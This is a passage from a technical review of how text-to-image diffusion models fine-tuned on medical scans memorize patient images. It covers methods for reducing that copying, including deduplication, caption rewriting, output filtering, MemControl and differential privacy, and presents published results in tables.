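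The researchers also report that the filter detects more than 97% of privacy threats. They measured this on real reference photographs that they had rotated, flipped or cropped, and they chose the filter's settings using the same photographs. A generator's copies may differ from the originals in other ways. The embedding mainly reflects large patterns and the position of the eye, but people are identified by the fine texture of the iris. An image with a student's iris under a different eyelid could therefore pass the filter. Testing for this would require iris-recognition software, which the study did not use.

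The filter made the remaining images less realistic on average. Measured against the reference photographs, the flagged images had an FID of 51.3 and the images that passed had an FID of 82.6. Uschmann and colleagues present this as a trade-off between realism and privacy, which makes sense because removing the images closest to real photographs will usually raise the FID.

However, part of the difference has other causes. The researchers generated images at ten guidance scales, which control how strongly the model follows the prompt. At scales above 10, the images were too colourful and looked artistic, and the filter rejected them less often. They make up 29% of the images that passed but 15% of those flagged. FID also tends to be higher for smaller sets, and the set that passed was less than half as large. A hospital that used only sensible guidance scales might lose less realism than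 the two figures suggest.

The share of flagged images also depended on the scale. Averaged over the four groups, it was 54% at the lowest scale (2.5), 82% at 5 and 44% at the highest (15). In a small survey, 24 optometry students were most likely to give a positive rating for use in teaching to images made at the lowest scale. A hospital could therefore reduce the number of rejected images by using the lowest scale instead of 5, while avoiding the artificial look of the highest scales.

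Uschmann and colleagues intend the system as an in-house service, in which the fine-tuned model stays inside the hospital and only images that pass the filter leave it. The filter would not protect patients if the hospital released the weights.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand images

In *CRAFT*, Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026) found almost no copies after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA for ten passes on small medical collections of 454 to 3,100 images. Their method, also called CRAFT, adds rewards to the training to make synthetic images more clinically accurate. One reward pulls the embedding of a synthetic image towards that of a training image, so they checked whether this led to copying.

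They compared the synthetic images with the training set and with held-out images from the same collection. The table shows the results for ordinary LoRA without the rewards. A near-duplicate is an image whose perceptual hash almost matches that of a training image. The distances are average cosine distances between embeddings.

| Collection | Training images | Near-duplicates | Distance to closest training image | Distance to closest held-out image |
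|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 3,100 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| Breast tissue slides | 1,040 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.176 |
| Chest X-rays | 495 | 2 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Retina photographs | 454 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.187 |

The synthetic images were almost as close to the held-out images as to the training images, whereas they would have been much closer to the training images if the models had mostly copied. The gap was largest for the retina photographs, which had only 196 held-out images, so the closest training image would tend to be closer than the closest held-out image by chance. With CRAFT's rewards, the two distances were also nearly the same, and there were again two near-duplicates among 200 synthetic X-rays.

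These averages rule out widespread copying, but they do not rule out a few copies. If 1% of the synthetic X-rays were exact copies, the average distance to the closest training image would fall by only about 0.0003. The researchers also found no images with an SSIM above 0.95, but this adds little evidence because SSIM misses copies in which the anatomy has moved slightly.

The choice of prompts is a more serious limitation. For training, Chung and colleagues had a language model write a separate description of every image, and a caption like that can act as a retrieval key for its image. But they tested for copying only with descriptions of held-out images. The results suggest that someone who writes a new prompt will rarely get a copy from such a model. They do not show what happens when someone uses a training caption or a close guess at one.

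No study discussed here has measured how many scans a text-to-image model copies after fine-tuning on the scans and accompanying reports of a few thousand patients. The attack in *MemControl* suggests that such models can copy, but it does not give a rate for the whole training set. The text-conditioned generator in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* does not provide that rate either, because its developers made it copy on purpose.

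To measure the copying rate, researchers would need to generate many images from each training caption and from the captions of held-out patients, then compare them with the whole training set. The difference between the two groups would show how much of the similarity comes from training on a patient's scan. Researchers would also need to vary the number of scans and training passes, as Dar and colleagues did for models trained from scratch, and compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at similar image quality. Until then, the hospital with 3,000 X-rays has no published rate to rely on and has to run this test on its own model.

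## Reducing copying by training choices and filtering

Changes to the training data or the training run affect what the model stores, so they can protect a published model as well as the images it generates. Rejecting copies after generation protects only the images. No measure in this section eliminates copying, and researchers tested several only on everyday pictures.

### Removing duplicates and splitting by patient

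If a scan appears in the training set eight times, the model trains on it eight times as often as on a scan that appears once, and starts copying it sooner. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a test on 50,000 small photographs, a few of which the researchers repeated between 2 and 800 times. For each image they measured a critical noise level, roughly the highest at which applying the model to the image repeatedly still preserves it. The median was about 0.14 both for training images that appeared once and for images outside the training set, but above 1.0 for training images repeated eight times or more. According to *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a model can memorize the repeated images while still producing new ones based on the rest, so good average results do not rule out memorization.

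Deduplication clearly reduced copying in the tests on everyday pictures. It cut suspected copies fivefold in the experiment by the developers of Stable Diffusion 3. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, it lowered the similarity between a LoRA model's outputs and its training images from 0.93 to 0.53 for celebrity faces, but only from 0.76 to 0.65 for drawings of Pokémon. Even curated collections contain many duplicates. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* removed 5,275 images when deduplicating a standard set of 50,000 photographs.

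A hospital can remove image files that it exported twice. Dutt and colleagues write that deduplication is impossible for medical images because they all look so similar, but this applies to deduplication with a general similarity threshold, which would delete scans of different patients. A hospital can also limit how many scans each patient contributes. Packhäuser, Folle and colleagues (2022), in *Generation of Anonymous Chest Radiographs Using Latent Diffusion Models*, allowed at most five follow-up X-rays per patient so that the generator would not learn the anatomy of people with many scans. They did not measure how much this helped, and such a limit discards data on how diseases progress.

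Deduplication can't prevent all copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 prompts from real users to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had deduplicated its training data. About 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5 in similarity to a training image, although some of these were false matches between simple pictures. The search covered only about 40% of the training data, so it would have missed some copies.

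The hospital should also divide its archive by patient before training. Held-out patients are needed to tell a copy from an ordinary resemblance later, although dividing the archive doesn't itself reduce copying. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) uses separate groups of patients for training the generator, training a diagnostic classifier, validation and testing. This leaves the generator fewer patients to learn from, which matters most for rare diseases.

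### Rewriting captions

A caption used for only one scan can lead the model to reproduce that scan, so the developer can try giving each scan several captions. Somepalli and colleagues tested different ways of doing this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 web images for 160 passes. They measured copying by the similarity score that only the closest 5% of outputs exceeded.

| Change to the captions | When | Similarity score |
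|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.638 |
| 20 extra captions per image, picked at random | Training | 0.420 |
| Noise added to the encoded caption | Training | 0.560 |
| Some captions replaced by random words | Training | 0.565 |
| Random words added or swapped in | Training | 0.638 |
| Random words added or swapped in | Generation | 0.524 |

Writing 20 extra captions per image reduced copying the most. It also helped when the training set contained duplicates with identical captions, lowering the copying score from 0.663 to 0.470. Somepalli and colleagues therefore suggest that developers can keep near-duplicates if they vary the captions. This could suit a hospital that wants to keep follow-up scans.

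They also found more copying when they trained the text encoder along with the U-Net. Chambon and colleagues got more realistic X-rays by training the text encoder, so a hospital may have to choose between more realistic images and less copying.

The evidence from X-rays is more limited. In *CheXGenBench*, generators trained on captions that a language model had rewritten had lower identity scores than those trained on the original reports, but each X-ray had only one new caption. Dutt recommends rewriting captions before training and replacing the uniform row of underscores in MIMIC-CXR with varied markers, but tests neither change. Varied markers could increase copying, because a marker that appears in only one caption makes that caption easier to tell apart from the others.

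A language model that paraphrases a report may also drop or add a finding, and the generator will then learn the wrong link between words and anatomy. Broad captions avoid this but give users less control over what they generate.

### Stopping early and augmenting

Copying usually starts some time after the images become good, so Favero and colleagues suggest stopping training before it begins. To find the stopping point, a developer can track the denoising error on held-out images and check generated images for copies. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes generating 32,768 images at regular checkpoints and counting near-exact replicas. A hospital can do the same with fewer images, but it will miss rare copies.

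Stopping training early does not reduce image quality if quality has already levelled off. With very few training scans, however, the model may start copying before its images are usable. It can also start copying duplicated scans and scans with unusual captions while the average error still looks normal, so the developer should test those scans separately. Using a smaller network does not remove the need to stop early. In a toy experiment in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), models of every size ended up producing only copies when trained long enough.

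In experiments by Dar and colleagues, augmentation sharply reduced copying of X-rays, but it made synthetic brain images unrealistic and barely reduced copying of heart CT scans. Developers also have to choose alterations that make medical sense. Flipping a chest X-ray left to right, for example, puts the heart on the wrong side.

### Limiting which parameters the model can change

The simplest way to limit capacity with LoRA is to use a low rank. The clearest numbers come from text, and image generators may respond differently. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), a language model fine-tuned on medical records memorized practically none of them at rank 4. At rank 1,024, it memorized almost half of the records that appeared ten times in the training data. The highest rank did not give the best accuracy, so some of this memorization brought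 no benefit.

Dutt and colleagues' MemControl searches for the best parts of the network to train. It starts from three methods that fine-tune only part of the U-Net. SV-DIFF adjusts the singular values of weight matrices, which strengthens or weakens patterns they already contain. DiffFit trains bias terms and small scaling factors, and attention tuning trains the attention layers. For each method, a mask of on-off switches determines which blocks or layers can change. SV-DIFF and DiffFit each have 13 switches, giving 8,192 possible masks, and attention tuning has 16, giving 65,536.

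The search works as follows:

1. Take 1% of the 110,000 training X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and add 100 X-rays with their captions, each repeated 50 times so that the model is likely to memorize them.
2. Choose a mask and fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this small set.
3. Measure image quality by FID on validation X-rays, and memorization by how strongly the captions of the 100 repeated X-rays change the noise prediction.
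4. Let an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, propose new masks based on both scores, and repeat.
5. Keep the masks that no other mask beats on both scores, and pick the one with the lowest average of the two.
6. Fine-tune the original model again with this mask, now on all 110,000 X-rays.

The chosen mask uses SV-DIFF in all layers that connect the image to the caption and in most of the other attention layers, training 0.019% of the U-Net's parameters. The table compares the final models. Distance is the average cosine distance from a synthetic image to its closest training image, and the last column counts images extracted by looking for repeated outputs.

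| Fine-tuning method | FID (lower is better) | Match with caption (higher is better) | Distance to training set | Extracted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 35.8 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 356 |
| Full, random words in captions | 67.5 | 0.58 | 0.041 | 320 |
| Full, threshold method | 25.4 | 0.62 | 0.048 | 298 |
| Attention tuning | 40.3 | 0.59 | 0.031 | 358 |
| DiffFit | 15.2 | 0.69 | 0.061 | 69 |
| SV-DIFF | 12.8 | 0.72 | 0.062 | 63 |
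| MemControl | 11.9 | 0.75 | 0.114 | 28 |
| MemControl, threshold method | 11.3 | 0.75 | 0.142 | 16 |

The threshold method, from Wen and colleagues, uses the effect of a caption on the noise prediction to detect and counter memorization during training.

Most of the improvement comes from SV-DIFF, which reduced the count from 356 to 63 without any search. MemControl then more than halved the remaining count. Attention tuning didn't help, so it matters which parameters a developer trains as well as how many. Adding random words to captions did little, but this was also the weakest training method in Somepalli and colleagues' test. Dutt and colleagues did not try the method that worked best in that test, multiple captions per image.

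The comparison may overstate MemControl's advantage. Full fine-tuning produced much worse images than SV-DIFF, which suggests that the run was too long or otherwise badly tuned, and a better run might also have copied less. The extraction count is uncertain too. When Dutt and colleagues repeated the comparison on everyday photographs, 105 images were counted as extracted from a Stable Diffusion model that they had not fine-tuned. Those must be false alarms or pictures from Stable Diffusion's original training. Full fine-tuning raised the number to 226, while fine-tuning with the mask found on X-rays gave 108, about the same as no fine-tuning.

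That result also suggests that a hospital could reuse the published mask instead of running the search, which requires a training run for every mask. But the search optimizes against X-rays repeated 50 times, so a mask that prevents those copies may not protect a scan that appears once with a rare caption. Even the best combination in the table left 16 suspected copies.

### Rejecting outputs that are too close to a training scan

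After training, the developer can compare every synthetic image with the training set and discard close matches. Packhäuser and colleagues did this with the search and verification networks from their re-identification study. They discarded a synthetic image if the verification network gave a probability above 0.5 that it showed the same patient as its closest training X-ray. They continued until the synthetic set had as many images of each disease as the real one.

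A diagnostic classifier trained on the filtered synthetic images had an average AUC of 78.1% on real X-rays, compared with 81.6% for one trained on real data. Packhäuser and colleagues do not report how many images they rejected or how well the classifier would have done without the filter, so it is unknown how much of this gap, if any, is due to filtering.

A developer can also reject candidates before decoding them into images. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* draws new latent vectors from a distribution fitted to the real ones and discards any that are too close to a real vector. This saves computation, but according to the study, the method provides no formal guarantee.

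If a filter rejects a share $\rho$ of new images by mistake, the developer has to generate $1/(1-\rho)$ images for each one it keeps. At 5%, few extra images are needed. The pixel filter that Koeken and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 84.3% of X-rays from unseen patients, which would mean generating more than six images for each one kept.

The more serious weakness is that a copy the detector misses goes straight into the release. If a generator makes $n$ images of which a share $c$ are copies, and the filter detects a share $r$ of the copies, the number that get through is on average

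$$n\,c\,(1-r)$$

If 2% of 5,000 generated images are copies and a detector catches 90% of them, ten copies remain. The misses are unlikely to be random. For instance, if the detector fails on blurred copies and the generator always blurs a certain patient's scan, every copy of that scan may pass. Repeating the same check then adds little, but a different type of detector might catch the copy. *Enabling PSO-Secure Synthetic Data Sharing Using Diversity-Aware Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses a filter to stop anyone singling out a patient from synthetic X-rays, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on that filter.

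Filtering may also fail to improve some privacy measures. In the 2026 lung CT contest, Regina and colleagues got their best overall privacy score, 0.549, from an ordinary training run. A variant with geometric filtering produced more realistic images but scored 0.492 on privacy.

### Privacy Distillation

Filtering a generator's outputs can also help make a safer model. In *Privacy Distillation*, Fernandez, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained one generator on real X-rays, filtered its outputs, and trained a second generator only on the remaining images. A hospital would release the second generator, which is never trained on real scans.

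One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 40,960 X-rays of 23,268 patients from MIMIC-CXR, using the summary of each report as the caption. The researchers then generated ten images for each caption, used an identity network to compare them with the caption's original X-ray, and removed any that scored at least 0.5. Of the rest, they kept the image that best matched the caption. This left 40,959 images for the second generator.

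| Training data for the classifier | Images that matched a patient | Classifier AUC on real X-rays | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | – | 0.863 | 0.698 |
| First generator's images | 4.24% | 0.830 | 0.645 |
| Second generator's images | 1.34% | 0.810 | 0.611 |

The share of matches fell by two thirds, to 1.34%, while the classifier lost another 0.02 of AUC. It is unclear how many matches were real. The identity network wrongly classified 0.84% of the pairs in its own test, so false alarms could account for much of the 1.34%. Heat maps showed that the network focused on the diseased area in patients with fluid around the lungs or a partly collapsed lung. Fernandez and colleagues think the generator had overfitted to features of individual patients, but the network may instead have matched two chests with the same disease.

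The procedure can also miss copies. It compared each image only with the X-ray behind its caption, so a copy of another patient's scan could enter the second training set. The final measurement used the same kind of network as the filter and would miss the same kinds of copies. A second generator can memorize a copy that the filter missed, just as the first memorized the original. Dar and colleagues likewise report that training a second model on filtered images reduces memorization but can make the images worse.

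Fernandez and colleagues also compare fine-tuning with training from scratch, which few studies do. With training captions as prompts, 2.2% of the fine-tuned model's images matched a patient, compared with 1.5% for the model trained from scratch. Without captions, the rates were 3.4% for the fine-tuned model and 5.7% for the model trained from scratch. Given the doubts about the network, these small differences don't show that either approach is safer.

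### Checking and steering during generation

Most filters check only finished images. The LCMem student can also check the noisy latents during sampling, because its developers trained it on noise as well as on clean images. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with a generator of celebrity faces that takes 32 steps. By step 20, the network matched at least 99.5% of the unfinished latents to their final images. A program could therefore reject a copy at that point, skipping the last 12 steps and the decoding. The test included no medical scans, and it compared each latent only with its own final image, so it doesn't show how many copies a search through the whole training set would catch at step 20.

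Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDiffusion*, go further and steer each image away from a particular training patient. They train one network to encode the diagnoses in a scan and another to encode the patient's identity, and then train a separate diffusion model on each code. To make an image, the program picks a real X-ray and calculates the starting noise from which the identity model would reproduce it. It then generates from that noise using a combination of the two models' predictions:

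$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_c+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_i)$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction based on the diagnoses and $\epsilon_i$ is the one based on identity. At $w=-1$ only the identity-based prediction is used, and the program reproduces the source X-ray. At $w=0$ only the diagnosis-based prediction is used. The method sets $w=1$, which pushes the image away from the source patient. It also records which X-ray each output started from, so an auditor can compare the two directly.

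LCMem compared about 45,000 outputs with all 91,843 training X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each output started from the noise of a training X-ray.

| Images | Matched the source patient | Matched another training patient |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays of unseen patients | – | 5.5% |
| Reconstruction ($w=-1$) | 95.0% | 5.8% |
| Diagnoses only ($w=0$) | 3.2% | 15.3% |
| TraceDiffusion ($w=1$) | 0.1% | 24.3% |
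| Ordinary generator with diagnostic labels | 0.1% | 6.8% |

The steering worked for the source patient, but almost a quarter of the images matched someone else in the training set, over four times the rate for real X-rays of new patients. For celebrity faces, the two rates were nearly equal (5.6% against 5.4%). Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the model for diagnoses, which already produced too many such matches. They suggest repeating the audit during sampling and steering again when it flags an image.

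An ordinary generator conditioned on the labels did at least as well on both counts, so for X-rays the method has so far offered the advantage of a record but no improvement in privacy. Providing that record makes generation take about twice as long and lowers the AUC of a classifier trained on the images by 3.78 points, compared with starting the same method from random noise. Dombrowski and colleagues offer the method as a form of accountability without a formal guarantee.

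### Why filters do not protect released weights

Rejecting copied images after generation leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who downloads the weights can generate the same copies without the filter. Guidance that steers generation away from copies has the same weakness, because a user can leave it out. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, one guidance method lowered similarity to the training faces from 0.93 to 0.40, a better result than deduplication achieved.

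Shipping the filter with the model would not solve this and could create a new leak. The filter would have to include the data it compares images with, usually the embeddings of all the training scans, and researchers have matched people's brain scans through such embeddings. A filter can protect a query interface as long as the hospital runs it on its own server.

An alternative for LoRA files is to edit the weights. The same study introduces Base-Anchored Filtering, which needs no training images. It splits the LoRA update into components and weakens or removes those that point away from the main directions of the base model's weights. A softer version lowered similarity from 0.93 to 0.52 for the faces and from 0.76 to 0.57 for the drawings, with no loss of visual quality. Nobody has shown that this works for scans. Stable Diffusion was trained on everyday pictures, so the components that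 the filter weakens or removes may include those that make an X-ray look like an X-ray.

### How filtering can remove rare cases

Scans with unusual captions are more likely to be copied, so a filter rejects a larger share of images of rare diseases than of common ones. Suppose 1% of the generated images show a rare disease, and the filter rejects 60% of these but only 5% of the others. The disease then makes up about 0.4% of the released set. Fernandez and colleagues suspect that their filter removed unusual cases this way and that this explains part of the classifier's loss.

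After filtering out copies, Packhäuser and colleagues generated more images until each disease reached its original share, but this may not restore the rare features that filtering removed. In Dombrowski and Kainz's experiment with planted marks and rare reports, 108 of the 111 generated images with a mark from ten training scans were copies, so a perfect filter would have left only 3. If a generator can show a rare feature only by copying a scan that has it, generating more images mostly produces more copies to reject.

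TraceDiffusion lost the most accuracy on chronic structural findings such as an enlarged heart, which are hard to separate from the patient's anatomy. A hospital can check for such losses by reporting the filter's rejection rate for each diagnosis and testing classifiers on each disease separately. If most images of a disease fail the filter, it may be more honest to leave that disease out of the release and say so.

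## Training with differential privacy

Unlike the measures in the previous section, differential privacy (DP) guarantees a limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training. This guarantee also holds against attacks not yet invented, and it covers the model's weights as well as the images it generates. However, DP lowers image quality, and its protection can still be weak if the hospital sets the limit too loosely or treats each image, rather than each patient, as one record.

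### The definition

Suppose the hospital could train its generator twice, once with a certain X-ray and once without it. Training involves chance, so each run could end in many different models. DP requires the probabilities of those models to be nearly the same in both cases. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

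$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

This $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is unrelated to the noise $\epsilon$ in diffusion model formulas. One X-ray can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1.11 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$, and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) say that $\delta$ is often smaller than one divided by the number of records. They regard an $\varepsilon$ below 10 as reasonable and one below 1 as strong.

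"Differ in one record" can mean adding or removing a record, or replacing one with another. For the same $\varepsilon$, a guarantee against replacement is about twice as strong, so readers comparing $\varepsilon$ values need to know which definition each study used.

Once a model satisfies the definition, nothing done with it afterwards can weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the private data. The hospital can therefore publish the weights or generate as many images as it likes. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) used a generator of small everyday photographs to train a classifier. Training on a million synthetic images instead of 50,000 raised the classifier's accuracy from 72.9% to 86.0%, with no further loss of privacy.

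### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training computes the average gradient of a batch of images, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. The usual private version is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of scans.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each scan.
3. Clip the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$ to length $C$.
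4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and divide by the batch size $B$.
5. Update the weights with the result.

In one formula, the update uses

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\right)g_i+\frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ holds one random number for each trainable weight and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Clipping limits the influence of an unusual scan, which might otherwise have a large gradient and pull the model strongly towards itself. The noise then hides most of what remains of that influence.

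Every step reveals a little about the data, and a program called an accountant works out the total. Adding up the costs is the simplest method, so 100 steps at $\varepsilon=0.1$ would cost 10. A better formula, known as advanced composition, gives

$$\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

for $k$ steps, or about 5.9 in this example if $\delta$ may grow by $\delta'=10^{-5}$. Modern accountants do better still, partly because they take into account that a given scan is missing from most batches. In practice, a developer fixes $\varepsilon$, the batch size and the number of steps, and then looks for the smallest $\sigma$ that meets the target.

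Training for more steps requires more noise at each step, while larger batches dilute the noise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned for only 200 steps, with 16,384 images in each batch. This is about 11 passes through their medical dataset of 302,436 images, compared with about 3,000 passes for Dar and colleagues' X-ray generator. They also averaged each image's gradient over 128 combinations of flips and noise levels before clipping it, which makes the gradient more reliable without using more of the privacy budget.

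### What epsilon means for an attacker

The definition limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a patient is in the training data. If $\delta$ is zero, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the attacker assigns to membership before and after studying the model. If the attacker starts at 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. At $\varepsilon=1$ they can rise to 2.72 to 99, which is a probability of 2.7%.

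| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 10, which many studies use, does not rule out an attacker becoming nearly certain whether a particular scan was in the training set. The guarantee limits what any attacker can learn, even one who has every other scan in the training set and unlimited computing power. A real attacker will usually learn far less than this limit allows.

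### Tighter bounds on reconstruction and re-identification

A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is only a rough summary of what a training algorithm reveals. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use a whole curve instead. Consider a membership test that wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of non-members. The curve $f(\alpha)$ gives the smallest share of members that any such test can miss. The researchers prove that

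$$\text{success}\le 1-f(\text{baseline})$$

where the baseline is the attacker's chance of succeeding without the model. The same bound covers reconstructing a record, inferring one of its attributes, and singling a person out. Kulynych and colleagues use "re-identification" for singling out, but acknowledge that it is only a necessary step towards it. An attacker who has singled out a record may still not know whose it is.

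The curve can give a much tighter bound on an attacker's success than $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone. For a single release protected by Gaussian noise, the curve is $f(\alpha)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\mu$ measures how much the release reveals. With $\varepsilon=10$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, $\mu$ is about 2. If the attacker could guess a record correctly 1% of the time without the release, the curve bounds the success rate with the release at 37%, while the bound from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone is practically 100%. If the attacker's chance without the release were one in a million, the curve's bound would be 0.3%.

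These bounds are averages over everything the algorithm might release. An attacker can be much more certain after an unlucky release, so the 37% is consistent with the table above.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which have an $\varepsilon$ of 10.6. By the standard analysis, an attacker's success rate could rise by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier, more careful method puts the limit at 73 points, and theirs puts it at 52. In a text classification task, the tighter bound let them use about 20% less noise at the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

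They also report that for a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the gain would be less than 0.001 points. This figure is less reassuring because the disease is so rare. Someone who guesses that nobody has it is already right 99.99% of the time, so by this measure no attack could gain more than 0.01 points, even one that identified every patient with the disease. The researchers warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by choosing too low a baseline.

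### One image or one patient

The "record" in the definition can be a single image or all of a patient's data. Most studies of medical images protect single images. If a patient has $k$ images in the training set, the guarantee for that patient weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$. With five images, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 becomes 10, and the upper limit on the confidence of an attacker who starts at 1% rises from 6.9% to 99.6%. The allowance for exceptions, $\delta$, grows even faster. In this example it increases by a factor of about 3,400, from $10^{-5}$ to about 3%.

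This conversion gives a worst-case bound, which Ponomareva and colleagues note can be loose. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together where possible, which for a hospital means all of a patient's scans. The developer can group each patient's scans into one record before clipping, or keep only one scan per patient. Both options leave fewer training records, so the same amount of noise disrupts training more. For example, the 10,000 X-rays that Dar and colleagues used came from only 2,587 patients.

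Published privacy guarantees can be weaker for a patient than for a single training record. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used patches of tissue slides, and a patient can contribute thousands of patches, so their $\varepsilon$ of 10 per patch may give the patient almost no guarantee of privacy. *On Differentially Private 3D Medical Image Synthesis with Controllable Latent Diffusion Models* (Daum, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) uses training scans of the heart from two phases of the heartbeat. If each phase counts as a record, the patient's $\varepsilon$ is at least twice the reported one.

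### What the guarantee does not cover

DP fine-tuning protects only the data used in fine-tuning. If the hospital starts from a model that someone else trained on X-rays without DP, the published weights may still contain copies of those patients' scans. A public base model's training data may even include some of the images that the hospital wants to protect. In *DP-SAPF*, a study of DP fine-tuning for Stable Diffusion, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) concede that such overlap is possible.

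If a developer trains a latent diffusion model's encoder and decoder on the private scans, that training also needs differential privacy and uses up part of the privacy budget. Daum and colleagues avoided this by training both only on public scans.

Developers usually try many settings and keep the best, and each trial run on private data adds to the total privacy loss. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point this out, yet they chose their settings for the medical dataset by comparing image quality on the training data. Their reported $\varepsilon$ appears to cover only the final run.

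The differential privacy guarantee also does not cover archive data that the hospital uses after training. If the hospital publishes synthetic images with prompts copied from real reports, the guarantee does not protect those reports. Filtering out images that are too close to a training scan may catch copies, but it uses the private scans again, so the earlier $\varepsilon$ no longer applies to the filtered set.

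### Results on medical images

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained a diffusion model on small everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node tissue images from several hospitals. They shrank the images from 96 by 96 pixels to 32 by 32. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the full-size Camelyon17 images and on OCT scans of the retina.

Daum and colleagues used heart MRI from about 42,000 exams in UK Biobank, a large British research collection. They pretrained their generator on public scans of 150 patients. The table gives the results of all three studies, including the accuracies of classifiers trained on the synthetic images and tested on real ones.

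| Images | ε | FID (lower is better) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue, 32 × 32 | 10 | – | 91.1% |
| Lymph node tissue, 96 × 96 | 1 | 139.0 | 72.5% |
| | 10 | 145.0 | 79.9% |
| | No DP | 118.0 | 81.2% |
| Retinal OCT, 128 × 128 | 1 | 85.4 | 44.6% |
| | 10 | 77.9 | 46.2% |
| | No DP | 71.8 | 50.3% |
| Heart MRI, 13 slices of 96 × 96 | 0.1 | 42.7 | – |
| | 1 | 29.7 | – |
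| | 10 | 26.8 | – |
| | No DP | 15.4 | – |

The 91.1% for the small tissue images is the most encouraging result. A classifier trained with DP directly on the real images reached 90.5%, and the best one trained without DP reached 96.5%. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did not report a generator without DP for comparison. Their task was simple, since the classifier only had to decide whether the centre of the image contained tumour. That centre measures about 11 by 11 pixels in the shrunken images, so they could not replace real slides for most other purposes.

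The heart scans looked fairly realistic but mostly did not match what the user requested. The correlation between the requested volume of the left ventricle and the volume in the image was 0.95 without DP and 0.21 at $\varepsilon=10$. The generator produced the requested phase of the heartbeat 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Daum and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.47 by exaggerating the effect of the request, but this worsened the FID from 26.8 to 29.3. The wall thickness of the heart was still unrelated to the request.

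DP reduces accuracy by more than the few points that Gong and colleagues' results suggest, because their model without DP used the same restricted form of fine-tuning, only without the noise. On everyday photographs, this restricted version scored 76.9%, while ordinary LoRA without DP scored 82.4% and the private model 74.6%. The full loss of accuracy from privacy there was therefore about 8 points instead of 2.

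Small differences between runs may be due to chance. With another base model, accuracy on the tissue images was 79.8% at $\varepsilon=1$, 71.7% at $\varepsilon=10$ and 72.4% without DP. The retinal images were of little use with or without DP, since guessing among the four classes would give 25% accuracy.

None of these measures shows how well a generator depicts rare diseases, where DP probably does the most harm. DP limits the influence of any single record, so a generator trained with a small $\varepsilon$ cannot reliably reproduce a feature that only one patient has. DP therefore causes, by design, the forgetting that Dombrowski and Kainz observed in ordinary generators.

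### Why public pretraining helps

A model trained from random weights has to learn edges, textures and anatomy from noisy gradients in a limited number of steps. A pretrained model has already learned much of this and needs the private data only for what is new. In Daum and colleagues' experiment, pretraining improved the FID at $\varepsilon=10$ from 92.5 to 26.8, although the public dataset was small.

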